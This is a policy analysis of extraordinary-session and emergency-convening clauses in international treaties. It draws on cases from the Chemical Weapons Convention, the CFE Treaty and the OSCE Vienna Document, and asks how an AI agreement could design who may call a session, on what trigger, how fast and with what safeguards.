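# Extraordinary sessions and emergency convening in international agreements, and how an AI agreement could use them

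## What an extraordinary session is and what a convening clause must settle

An extraordinary session is a meeting of an international agreement's parties, or of its governing body, outside the regular schedule. Many treaties allow one, often called a "special session", so that governments can meet when the next scheduled meeting would come too late. The convening clause is the treaty text that allows such a session and sets out who may call it, on what grounds, with what support and by what deadline. Drafters of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to include such a clause.

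The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what a convening clause is for. Its parties meet for one week a year in The Hague, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. OPCW's *Annotated Provisional Agenda for the Thirtieth Session* (2025) shows that the parties chose the week of 24 November 2025 in December 2021, and it lists proposed dates for later sessions up to November 2030. If a chemical attack happened in January, the victims' government would have to wait about ten months for the next regular session. The Convention also allows special sessions, which can meet sooner, and states have used them. OPCW (2018) announced on 5 June 2018 that the parties would meet on 26 June, because 11 countries had asked for a special session and more than the required 64 had agreed.

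### The bodies that meet

An ordinary session is part of the normal meeting schedule; the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the term "regular session". InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, defines an extraordinary conference of the parties as one held outside that schedule. It lists 13 agreements with provisions on such conferences, including the climate convention and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste.

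"Special" and "extraordinary" mean the same thing in most texts. The World Health Organization's page *Special sessions of the Executive Board* describes special sessions as "extraordinary meetings" for events that require immediate action. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception, because it also uses "special session" for the periodic reviews of the treaty, which are scheduled and therefore not extraordinary.

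A convening clause has to name the body that is to meet. Treaties with a permanent organisation typically have these:

- The plenary is the body in which every party sits. For chemical weapons it is the Conference of the States Parties. OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists 157 states that took part in November 2025.
- The governing board is a smaller body of states, elected or appointed, that acts between plenary sessions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* this is the Executive Council, whose 41 members serve two-year terms. Besides its regular sessions it meets as often as its work requires, so it can meet early without any special clause.
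- The secretariat is the permanent staff, under a director-general or executive secretary. The OPCW's secretariat includes the inspectors, and its Director-General receives the requests for special sessions.

### The six questions

- Who may call a session? It can be the plenary itself, the board, the head of the secretariat or a single party. Where one party may ask, drafters often add a support threshold, meaning the share or number of parties that must back the request before the session has to take place.
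- On what trigger? The trigger is the event, finding or measured value that permits or requires a session. A drafter can leave the ground open, describe it in general words such as "urgent", or tie it to something that people can count.
- Who certifies the trigger? Certification is the step in which a named person or body confirms that the trigger has occurred. Without it, governments may spend the first days disputing the facts.
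- By what deadline must the parties meet? A number of days means little until the text also fixes the moment at which the count starts.
- With what powers? Some sessions can only discuss or recommend, while others can bind the parties. A session may also be able to adopt an interim measure, a time-limited decision or recommendation that applies until the parties can settle the matter.
- With what protection against misuse? A state can call a session to embarrass a rival. The result is a false alarm, a session with no emergency behind it. The opposite failure is a missed alarm, an emergency for which nobody called a session in time. Safeguards against false alarms tend to make missed alarms more likely.

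A drafter has to settle these terms together. An open trigger is tolerable when the support threshold is high, since many governments must then agree that the matter deserves a meeting. If one state can call a session alone, the clause must rely on the trigger and its certification to screen out unwarranted requests. Every party will be more careful about who may call a session if it has wide powers, because a binding decision can harm the states that opposed it more than a discussion can.

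### The six questions applied to one clause

Paragraph 12 of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is short enough to check in full against this list. The Conference holds a special session when it decides to, when the Executive Council requests one, when any member requests one and a third of the members support it, or for a periodic review. Except for reviews, the session must follow within 30 days after the Director-General receives the request, unless the request specifies otherwise.

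Some of the missing answers are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, on consultation and fact-finding, and in the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013).

| Question | Answer in Article VIII(12) | Related text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who may call | The Conference, the Executive Council, or any member with the support of one third | Rule 6: the Director-General asks all members whether they concur |
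| Trigger | None | Article IX(7): a compliance doubt still open after 60 days, or one that the requesting state believes to be urgent |
| Certification | None | None for special sessions |
| Deadline | 30 days from receipt of the request, unless the request specifies otherwise | Rule 7: at least 21 days' notice; Rule 17: agenda within nine days |
| Powers | None stated | Article VIII(18) to (21): recommendations and decisions, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails |
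| Misuse | No penalty; only the one-third threshold | Rule 18: the provisional agenda contains only the items in the request or decision; Article VIII(36): the Council may take up abuse of rights |

The clause settles nearly everything about who may call a special session. The Convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, so a third now comes to 65 states. A smaller gap concerns requests by the Executive Council, which Article VIII does not classify as questions of procedure or of substance. The Council decides procedural questions by a simple majority of all its members (21 of 41) and questions of substance by two thirds (28). In case of doubt it has to treat a question as one of substance, so a state that wants the Council to request a session should plan on 28 votes.

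Neither the Director-General nor the secretariat can call an extraordinary session of the Conference. If inspectors have a doubt about compliance that they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the secretariat must inform the Council. Their concern therefore reaches the Conference only if the Council or a group of states takes it up.

Paragraph 12 does not specify grounds for calling a special session. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the Convention describes special sessions as a means to address "serious problems in implementing the Convention", but the treaty contains no such condition. Under Article IX(7), however, a state that has asked the Council to clarify a doubt about another state's compliance may request a special session if the doubt remains after 60 days, or immediately if it believes the matter is urgent. The request still needs the support of a third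 of the members. A state with some other reason can request a session under paragraph 12, provided that the subject falls within the scope of the Convention.

Under Rule 6, the Director-General must immediately inform the other members of a request and ask whether they concur, but has no role in judging whether the concern has substance. In effect, the support of 65 governments takes the place of a finding of fact. The advantage is that no official can stop a session by refusing to certify the concern. The drawback is that each of those governments has to form a view of disputed evidence, possibly without a common account of what happened.

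On the ordinary reading of Rule 6, the 30-day deadline runs from the day the Director-General receives the request, not from the day the last necessary supporter agrees. Rule 7 requires 21 days' notice of the session. To hold a session on day 30, the Director-General has to send the notice by day nine, which is also the last day for sending out the agenda. If the necessary support comes later than that, the Director-General cannot comply with both rules, unless the request itself names a later date. "The request" could also be read as a request that already has the support of the required third of members, which would leave more time. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and it sets no deadline for members to answer the Director-General.

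The rules for meetings under the ozone treaties, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), avoid this difficulty. They also require the support of one third of the parties, but supporters have six months to come forward. A separate period of ninety days starts on the date their number reaches a third, so its starting point is clear. Together the two periods can take about nine months, which is too long for an emergency. An emergency clause would do well to keep two separate periods but make each last days rather than months.

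Paragraph 12 governs only the holding of the meeting. The Conference's powers at that meeting come from the paragraphs on its general powers. It may make recommendations and take decisions on any matter related to the Convention that a party raises, and it must take the measures necessary to ensure compliance. The parties look for consensus first. If they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, and after that two thirds of those present and voting can decide. Article IX(7) is worded more narrowly and provides only that a special session on a compliance doubt may "recommend" measures. Whether this limits the Conference's general powers is open to argument, which a drafter could prevent with one sentence.

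### How the same treaty treats misuse of inspections

The absence of a penalty for misuse stands out because the Convention guards carefully against misuse of challenge inspections. Under Article IX, a state may demand such an inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another state that it suspects of breaking the treaty, but it must refrain from unfounded requests. Within 12 hours of receiving a request, the Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarter majority of all its members if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Neither of the two states concerned takes part in that decision. After the inspection, the Council examines whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, considers whether that state should bear some of the cost.

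No comparable procedure exists for special sessions. The Council could address a bad-faith request through its general power over abuse of rights in Article VIII(36), but that provision sets no time limit and no consequence for the requesting state beyond a call to put things right. The difference is probably because a single state can trigger a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors into a particular country's facilities. A special session needs the support of a third of the membership and does not involve entering anyone's facilities. If the drafters of another agreement lower that threshold, this reason no longer holds, and they would need something closer to the inspection rules.

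Rule 18 also makes it harder for a state to call a special session on one subject and use it for another. The provisional agenda contains only the items in the decision or request that led to the session. Adding an item takes a two-thirds vote, and the Conference must then wait two days before discussing it, unless two thirds agree to discuss it sooner.

### Notifying, convening and deciding

People easily confuse three steps in an emergency response. Notifying means telling governments or an international body that something has happened, convening means bringing the parties together, and deciding means settling what they must, may or should do next. Each step has its own timing, so a regime can be fast at one and slow at the next.

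The Chemical Weapons Convention sets shorter deadlines for passing messages than for convening its members. When a state asks the Council to obtain clarification from another state, the Council must forward the question within 24 hours. The other state has ten days to reply, and the Council must pass on the answer within another 24 hours. Convening the whole membership can take 30 days. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, the Council must also bring the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council, and it need not wait for a special session to do so. This is also a notification, but the bodies that receive it have powers of their own.

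A meeting that opens on time may still decide little. At the November 2025 session, a working group on the rules for electing Council members reported that views diverged too strongly for consensus. OPCW records that the Conference extended the group's mandate until the next session. This was ordinary business, but an extraordinary session faces the same difficulty when the parties disagree, and a short convening deadline does not resolve their disagreement.

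A treaty can avoid slow decisions by letting action proceed unless a majority stops it. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, so a divided Council does not delay it. The drafters chose the opposite rule for measures in the Conference, which require two thirds to agree.

A drafter who reads that a regime reacts "within 24 hours" should therefore find out which step the figure describes. Governments that are notified quickly but have no right to convene a meeting are each left to respond alone. A meeting can also be convened quickly, but if no one has a duty to notify, most delegates will know only what they have read in the press.

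### Why the matter arises for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers replace such models within months, so the models discussed at one annual plenary could be out of date by the next. An AI agreement might set a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability in a model at which stated duties begin, such as the ability to give a novice effective help in making a chemical weapon. A model can cross such a threshold the week after a session ends. The parties might also need to meet over an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm or acts outside its authorisation. Near misses and unauthorised acts are included because they can give warning before anyone is harmed.

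The developer is also often the first to see the problem. A chemical attack leaves casualties, so governments can gather their own evidence of it. But a dangerous AI ability may first appear in a company's internal tests, where no government learns of it unless the company reports it. Companies are not parties to treaties and could not call a session under a clause like Article VIII(12). If drafters copied that clause unchanged into an AI agreement, the secretariat could not call one either. Using the right to convene would then depend on requiring developers to report to a government, most likely through national law, and requiring that government to pass the report on.

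## Choosing who may call a session and how much support they need

An agreement can let a single state, a group of states of a certain size, or a body such as a governing board call an extraordinary session. Under some agreements, one government can bring all the others together within days, while under others it first has to win the support of a third of the parties, which can take months. None of the clauses compared here lets a secretariat call a session on its own authority.

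The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), signed in 1990, limits the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons of NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries. It sets the lowest possible threshold for calling a conference, because any single party can do so if it considers that "exceptional circumstances relating to this Treaty" have arisen. The Dutch government, as depositary (the keeper of the treaty's official documents), must then convene it. OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty* (2007) gives the full text of the rule, Article XXI. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Russia, Ukraine and the United States all belong, also has a procedure that a single state can start over unusual troop movements, set out in OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*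 (1999).

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, requires more support to call an extraordinary session. Article 48(a) of ICAO's published text of the Chicago Convention, its founding treaty, allows either the Council or one fifth of the member states to call an extraordinary Assembly.

One third is the usual threshold in environmental treaties. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer uses it (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Article 6*), as do the draft rules for the climate convention (UNFCCC, *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties*, 1994) and the convention on desertification (UN General Assembly, *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties*, 1996). CITES (1973), the convention on trade in endangered species, sets the same threshold for an extraordinary meeting on amendments.

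| Agreement | Who may call | Support needed | Deadline for the meeting | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Any party that sees exceptional circumstances | None beyond the caller | 15 days after receipt of the request | Article XXI(2) |
| CFE Treaty, to consider an amendment | Parties acting together | Three parties | 21 days after receipt of the requests | Article XXI(3) |
| Vienna Document 1999 | The state that asked about troop movements, or the state that had to answer | None beyond the caller | 48 hours | Paragraphs 16.3 and 16.3.1 |
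| Chicago Convention | The Council, or member states | One fifth, if states call | None | Article 48(a) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Conference, the Executive Council, or any member | One third, if a member calls | 30 days after receipt of the request | Article VIII(12) |
| Vienna Convention (ozone) | The Conference, or any party | One third within six months, if a party calls | 90 days after support reaches one third | Article 6(2); rule 4(3) and (4) |
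| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | The parties meeting together, or any party | As for the Vienna Convention | As for the Vienna Convention | Rule 4(3) and (4) |
| Climate convention | The Conference, or any party | One third within six months, if a party calls | 90 days after support reaches one third | Draft rule 4(3) and (4) |
| Desertification convention | The Conference, or any party | One third within three months, if a party calls | 90 days after support reaches one third | Draft rule 4(3) and (4) |
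| CITES, to consider amendments | Parties acting together | One third | None, but parties must have the text 90 days before | Article XVII(1) and (2) |

### Time lost in gathering support

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the ozone rules both set the threshold at one third, but the ozone rules allow much more time. On the ordinary reading of the Convention, supporters must be found within the 30 days, while the ozone rules allow six months to find them before a further 90 days begin. Under the ozone rules, if the secretariat circulated a request on 1 January, the last necessary supporter could come forward at the end of June and the parties could meet in late September.

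Even if a request for a session won enough support immediately, the parties could not meet quickly. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Rules of procedure for meetings of the Conference of the Parties* require the secretariat to give two months' notice of every meeting, with no exception for extraordinary ones, and the draft climate rules require the same. A party that calls a session under either set of rules therefore waits at least two months and possibly nine. The climate convention holds an ordinary session every year, so an extraordinary session that took nine months to convene would often come only slightly sooner than the next ordinary one.

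The negotiators of the desertification convention shortened the period for gathering support to three months, which brings the maximum down to about six. Their 1996 draft also included an option, still in square brackets because it was unsettled, to require two months' notice only for ordinary sessions. The secretariat would then have announced the date and place of an extraordinary session in the same message that told the parties of the request. An emergency clause could do the same, so that governments can book travel and prepare instructions while supporters are still being counted.

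Long periods may do little harm where the problem develops over years, as ozone loss does, but it would be a mistake to copy the wording into an agreement on a faster-moving problem. "One third of the parties" looks like the same rule wherever it appears, but the delay comes from the periods attached to it.

A clause with no deadline can be slower still. ICAO's Article 48(a) allows an extraordinary Assembly "at any time" but sets no date by which it must meet. ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026), dated 3 July, announced a session for 19 and 20 November, almost 20 weeks later. States will elect four additional Council members because an amendment enlarging the Council took effect on 12 June. The election is not urgent, and the session is extraordinary only because it falls outside the three-year cycle. In an emergency, the same wording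 would leave the date to whoever arranges the meeting.

### How many states each threshold means

The same fraction requires very different numbers of states in a large agreement and a small one. The Chemical Weapons Convention and ICAO each have 193 members, but an AI agreement might start with far fewer. The table compares 193 parties with 40, and adds a simple majority and two thirds, which a drafter might also consider. The last three columns cover a bloc of 27 states, the size of the European Union, that always act together.

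| Support threshold | States needed out of 193 | States needed out of 40 | Can the bloc of 27 call alone among 193? | Can the bloc of 27 call alone among 40? | Can the other 13 of the 40 call without the bloc? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One fifth | 39 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One third | 65 | 14 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | 97 | 21 | No | Yes | No |
| Two thirds | 129 | 27 | No | Yes | No |

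Among 193 parties, the bloc needs outside partners to meet every threshold except a call by one party. It is 12 states short of a fifth and 38 short of a third. Among 40 parties, it meets every threshold alone, including two thirds, for which it has exactly the number of states required.

The last column matters more for a small agreement. The 13 states outside the bloc can call a session if the threshold is one fifth, but at one third they are one state short even if they all agree. At one third or higher, the bloc therefore decides whether an emergency session takes place. A drafter who chose one third because it works in the Chemical Weapons Convention would give the bloc this control, probably without meaning to.

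A smaller fraction would solve this, and so would counting supporters differently. For example, the rule could require five states, including at least one outside the bloc. Any five of the 13 could then call a session by themselves, but the bloc would need at least one of them to support its request.

The drafter also has to decide whether the bloc's own organisation counts as a supporter. The ozone rules allow a "regional economic integration organization", such as the European Union, to be a party. It casts as many votes as it has member states in the agreement, and it may not vote if they do. These voting rules leave unclear whether the organisation's backing for a request counts in addition to its members'. If the Union joined a 40-party agreement as the 41st party, the two-thirds threshold would rise from 27 to 28, and its 27 members could reach it on their own only if the Union's support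 also counted.

A threshold can also be a fixed number. Under the CFE Treaty, for example, three of the 30 parties, or a tenth, can demand an amendment conference. As an agreement gains members, a fixed number becomes easier to reach, while a fraction requires more states. ICAO's first extraordinary Assembly met in June 1961 at the request of twelve states, according to the summary *International Civil Aviation Organization* (2009). In 1962, ICAO's members approved an amendment setting the present threshold of one fifth (United Nations Treaty Series, 1976). Twelve states would be about 6 per cent of today's membership, and one fifth is 39 states.

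### Calling a session and filling the room

A session with enough support to be called may still be unable to act, because the rules also set a quorum, the number of parties that must be present. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 65 states can obtain a session but 97 must attend it. The ozone rules are stricter and allow the president to let the debate proceed only when two thirds of the parties are present. One third of the parties can therefore call a meeting, but slightly more than a third can prevent it from starting by not attending. The draft climate rules require one third of the parties to be present to open a debate and two thirds to make a decision.

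The climate rules are the better model for an emergency because governments that want to hear the facts can begin without the others, whose absence can delay only the decision. A high support threshold offers some protection against low attendance, since states that asked for a session will usually attend it. If a single state can call a session, the drafter lacks that assurance and has to consider the quorum more carefully.

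### A call by one party: the CFE conference of 2007

Russia used the CFE Treaty's single-party rule on 28 May 2007, when it asked the Netherlands to convene a conference in Vienna from 12 to 15 June. The opening date was the fifteenth day after the request, the latest the treaty allowed. The 30 parties met as requested, so the clause worked in the narrow sense that one state could bring about a meeting on time.

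The circumstances that Russia called exceptional, NATO's enlargement and NATO countries' failure to ratify the adapted treaty that the parties signed in 1999, had developed over several years. Article XXI requires the party calling a conference to state its reason, so that other governments can prepare, and requires the conference to consider the circumstances in the request. But a party may make the request whenever it "considers" the circumstances exceptional. The Netherlands had no power to examine Russia's view, and the other 29 parties could not reject it until they met.

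Both sides repeated known positions at the conference, according to Peuch's RFE/RL report *Russia* (2007). The Russian delegation circulated six proposals, including bringing the adapted treaty into force by 1 July 2008, lowering NATO's weapons limits, ending the special limits on where Russia could place forces on its own territory, and including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The United States and its allies replied that they would ratify once Russia had withdrawn its troops from Georgia and from Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova. The conference ended without a joint statement (OSCE, *Extraordinary Conference of States Parties to CFE Treaty ends in Vienna*, 2007).

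A higher threshold would probably have prevented the session. Peuch reports that only four parties had formally approved the adapted treaty: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. If only those four had backed the request, it would have fallen short of both a fifth of the 30 parties (six) and a third (ten). Four would have been enough for an amendment conference, which needs three, but Russia would then have needed partners and a proposed amendment.

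It is less clear whether preventing the session would have been good. President Putin had threatened on 26 April to freeze Russia's commitments under the treaty, and earlier talks between Russia and NATO had failed. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* read the proposals as an ultimatum. On that reading, the session was part of a pressure campaign, and the single-party rule helped Russia convene it. Still, the other parties received the demands in writing and could answer them before Russia acted. The session took four days of their diplomats' time, and the conference could not impose anything on them. That burden is tolerable when a session can only discuss, but a single party's right to call one would be much harder to accept if the session could bind members.

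### A call by one party: Ukraine in February 2022

Under the Vienna Document, a state goes through three steps before all participating states have to meet. A state worried about unusual and unscheduled military activity first asks the state concerned for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can demand a meeting between the two within another 48 hours. Either state can then ask for a meeting of all participating states, which the OSCE's chair must convene within 48 hours. A state that acts without delay can get from its first question to a full meeting in about six days.

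Those details come from the 1999 text, which was revised in 2011. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) includes the first two deadlines in its summary of the document. Paragraph 16.3 of the 2011 version, which Ukraine used, still provides for the meeting of all participating states.

Ukraine went through all three steps as Russian forces gathered near its borders:

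- On 11 February 2022 it activated the procedure, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*.
- By 13 February it had no answer and called for a meeting. A Russian letter arrived after the 48 hours had run out, Suspilne reported, and Ukraine rejected it as late and empty of substance.
- On 15 February the meeting with other OSCE states took place without Russia. The date is in OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022), the journal of a regular meeting two days later.
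- On 16 February Ukraine's foreign minister asked for a joint meeting of the OSCE's two regular decision-making bodies within 48 hours, as quoted in Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*.
- On 18 February that meeting opened at ten in the morning, again without Russia.

The whole sequence took seven days, close to the fastest the rules allow. A clause that required support from a third of the members could not be relied on to work as quickly.

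Russia denied that the trigger had occurred, but did not dispute Ukraine's right to request consultations. TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless* quotes the Russian delegation as describing "routine and scheduled military exercises", while the procedure covers only activities that are unusual and unscheduled. The Vienna Document names nobody who could have ruled on whether the exercises met that test. Russia also objected in advance to any decision at the joint meeting.

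On 17 February the Russian delegation attended the regular weekly meeting of the Permanent Council, one of the two bodies, and made a long statement mocking the warnings of an "imminent invasion", but the next day it stayed away from the special meeting on the same subject. OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) lists statements by 23 delegations in a little over two hours, and no decision. At the special meeting, six days before Russia invaded, Ukraine recommended measures including the withdrawal of the additional troops, but its delegation predicted that Russia would most likely ignore proposals from the meeting.

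Russia had refused before. In 2014 it also failed to give details of its activities and refused to attend meetings, according to a statement by the US mission to the OSCE in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request* (2022). Ukraine used the procedure again in April 2021, and a joint meeting followed on 14 April. Ukraine's envoy later complained that Russia had acted on none of the recommendations that EU states prepared for it. By 2022 every participating government had reason to expect that Russia would not attend.

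Ukraine could probably have met a high threshold in this case, given time. Its delegation reported that 44 states had attended the earlier consultations, and called that an absolute majority of the participating states. The single-state rule saved Ukraine the days it would have spent collecting signatures, and gave other governments an early, shared account of the troop numbers. But no choice of threshold could have made the state under suspicion attend or answer.

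### Agreements with only two parties

The OSCE meetings went ahead without Russia because dozens of other states came. Under an agreement between two states, a meeting fails if either one does not appear, whether one state can call it alone or both must agree to hold it. Those are the only two options, so a support threshold has no meaning.

This matters for AI because an early agreement could well be between two governments. Its drafters would do better to focus on what happens when a state stays away than on who has the right to call a meeting. One option is to let the state that did attend take a specified step, such as suspending a particular duty for 30 days. Another is to bring in outsiders. The Vienna Document lets either side invite other interested states to the smaller meeting, puts the OSCE's chair in charge of it, and requires a report to all participating states. If a government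 stays away, its absence is then at least on the public record. That was not enough to change Russia's behaviour, so drafters should not rely on publicity alone.

### Low or high

The main argument for a low threshold is that the first state to see a danger may be the only one that can see it. Other governments may need weeks to form a view, or may keep quiet because they do not want to offend a powerful neighbour or supplier. A state that has to collect signatures also has to share its evidence with every government it approaches, and some of that evidence will be secret. This difficulty could be acute with AI. Few states host the companies that build frontier models, so most of the parties a caller needs to persuade would have no information of their own.

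A high threshold filters out calls that serve one state's campaign, as Russia's arguably did in 2007. It also shows, before anyone travels, whether enough governments care about the matter to act on it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that cannot get one third of the members to support a meeting is unlikely to win the two-thirds vote it may need to adopt a measure. But a high threshold is a poor filter when there are few parties and one bloc is large, because whether a session is held then depends more on what the bloc wants than on how serious the event is.

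It is probably best to set different thresholds for different kinds of meeting. The Vienna Document gives a single state the right to an explanation, then to a small meeting, then to a full one, so the state can act alone but must first give the other side a chance to answer. The CFE Treaty lets one party call a discussion but requires three when the aim is to amend the treaty. Under an AI agreement, any party could similarly obtain an explanation and an urgent discussion within days, while a session with power to bind the parties would need support from a larger fraction of them, chosen to suit the actual membership.

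## Sessions called by a third of the members: chemical attacks in Salisbury and Syria

On 29 May 2018, eleven governments requested a special session on chemical attacks in Britain, Syria and elsewhere under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a third of its members to support such a request. Four weeks later, the session told the OPCW's secretariat to identify who was behind attacks in Syria, which the secretariat previously had no mandate to do. Official papers give dates for almost every step, so the case is a good test of a convening clause that sets a high threshold but doesn't specify which events justify a session.

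### The events behind the request

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility. In early April, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018).

No international body could any longer name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish that an attack had taken place, but not who had carried it out. Identifying the perpetrators had been the job of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the United Nations set up in 2015 under a Security Council resolution. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, a blog analysis of OPCW votes, recounts that Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate in November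 2017, after the mechanism had held Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

### Russia's request to the Executive Council

A request from one state, Russia, led to an emergency meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council within days. The OPCW's *Salisbury Documents*, a list of official papers, dates the notice of the request to 30 March, and the Council met on 4 April.

Russia, supported by Iran and China, proposed a joint British-Russian investigation of the Salisbury poisoning. The proposal needed 28 votes and failed. Six members voted in favour and 15 against, with 17 abstentions, two members absent and one not entitled to vote, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* (2018). Both governments still claimed success. The Wire's *India Abstains on Russian Proposal for Joint Probe Into Salisbury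 Attack* reported that Russia's ambassador counted the abstentions as refusals to support Britain. British officials stressed that Russia had won only six votes.

The Council met again on 16 and 18 April. At the second meeting, the Director-General reported that four laboratories had analysed the Salisbury samples, and that the secretariat had sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other members (OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018)). Members therefore had a shared technical account of the Salisbury case before anyone asked them to support a special session, but they had none for Douma because the Fact-Finding Mission had not yet reported.

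The April vote also gave Britain a reason to go to the full Conference instead of the Council. Only 15 Council members had voted against Russia's proposal, so Britain could not count on getting the 28 votes it needed there for a proposal of its own. Its chances were better in the Conference, where abstentions do not count.

### From request to decision in 29 days

Sanders-Zakre reports that a French-led coalition of 34 countries first called for a special session at a meeting in Paris on 18 May. The formal steps followed quickly.

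| Date in 2018 | Step | Days after the request |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | The Director-General receives the request and informs all members | 0 |
| 4 June | The Executive Council draws up the agenda | 6 |
| 5 June | The OPCW announces that more than 64 members support the request | 7 |
| 26 June | The session opens | 28 |
| 27 June | The Conference adopts the decision and closes the session | 29 |

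Eleven states made the request: Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Poland, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) and the Director-General's note of 30 May both give this list. Sanders-Zakre instead counts "the United Kingdom and 11 other countries", which would make 12.

The dates also help clarify when the 30-day deadline starts. The UK government's *UK calls for special conference of chemical weapons watchdog* (2018), issued on the day of the request, counted the 30 days from the letter, and the session opened within that limit. This practice fits the ordinary reading of the rules but does not settle the question, because enough members had agreed within a week. The public announcement of the dates came exactly 21 days before the opening, the shortest notice allowed, so the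 notice period did not conflict with the deadline.

The Council did not cause delay when it drew up the agenda, though it could have. OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2018) records that the meeting lasted 52 minutes, from 15:12 to 16:04. The Council had little to decide because the request contained only one item of substance, "Upholding the global ban against chemical weapons use".

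The deadline covered only the last part of the response. The request came 86 days after the Salisbury poisoning and about six months after the end of the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Some of that time went into diplomacy. Johnson's statement to Parliament, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), described wide consultation on the draft decision and a "particular effort in the weeks prior to the Conference". A group that needs a third of the members to call a session and two thirds of the votes to pass a decision has good reason to check its support before requesting one.

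### The objection that there was no emergency

At the Council meeting of 4 June, Russia read out a statement on behalf of China, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and itself. The text is in OPCW's *Joint Statement* (2018). The five states argued that a special session needed a "meaningful and highly important reason" as well as the support of a third of the members. In their view, concern over the continuing use of chemical weapons was not such a reason, and members could discuss it at the Council's sessions in July and October, at the regular session of the Conference or at the periodic review of the treaty, all of which were already scheduled.

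The Convention contains no such condition, and the Council drew up the agenda as requested. But the five states had a fair point about timing, because the next regular session was due in November, a little under five months after the special session. Whether meeting earlier justified a special session depends on how likely further attacks were while nobody could name those responsible. The sponsors could cite attacks in four countries since 2012, and the five states' statement did not address the missing power to identify perpetrators.

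The sponsors could have used Article IX(7), which covers unresolved doubts about compliance and needs the same one-third support. They instead used the general rule in Article VIII, which suited their purpose better. Article IX(7) deals with doubts about a particular state, but the sponsors wanted to discuss several attacks and a gap in the OPCW's powers. They also wanted a decision, and Article IX(7) mentions only recommendations.

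### Eighty-two votes out of 193 members

The session opened on 26 June with 152 states taking part, which Johnson called the largest attendance at any Conference up to then. Members first voted on the agenda, which needed only a simple majority, and approved it by 98 to 9. Five states that voted for the agenda (Belarus, Botswana, Kazakhstan, Uganda and Uzbekistan) voted against the decision the next day.

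Britain had submitted a draft decision with 30 co-sponsors. Its delegation asked the chair to check for consensus immediately and, if there was none, to schedule a vote for exactly 24 hours later, Arab News reported. Russia, Iran and Syria accused Britain of breaking the rules, but the chair found that the request followed them. The required 24-hour delay before the vote therefore fitted into a two-day session.

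Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. None of the five won more than 23 votes, and each drew at least 76 against. The Conference then adopted the British draft by 82 votes to 24.

Only votes for or against count towards the required two thirds. The decision needed 71 of the 106 such votes and received 82, or 77.4 per cent. Another 46 states took part in the session without voting for or against. If 18 of them had voted no, the decision would have failed. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the abstentions at 26, while The Trench counts 27.

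The number of supporters hardly changed between the request and the vote. More than 80 countries had backed the call for a session, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary calls for international action on chemical weapons*. This was more than the clause required, and it gave the sponsors a margin in the vote. A group that only just met the one-third threshold would have fallen short of the 71 votes needed.

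### The new task for the secretariat

OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) treats Syria differently from the rest of the world. Paragraph 10 instructs the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting all information that may bear on the origin of the weapons. It covers attacks in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found, or later finds, that chemical weapons were used or probably used, unless the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already reported on them. Because the paragraph includes later findings, the Conference could act before the mission had finished its work on Douma.

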